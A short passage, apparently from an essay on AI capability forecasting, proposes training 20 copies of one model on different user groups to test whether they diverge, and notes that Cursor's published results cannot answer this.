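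Researchers could also give 20 copies of one model to different groups of users and train each copy with the same amount of compute. If the copies still had similar abilities after six months, a forecaster could mostly rely on the starting model and the compute. If they had diverged widely, the forecaster would need to know what each copy had encountered. Cursor's published results can't answer either question, because they cover average improvements in a single shared product.
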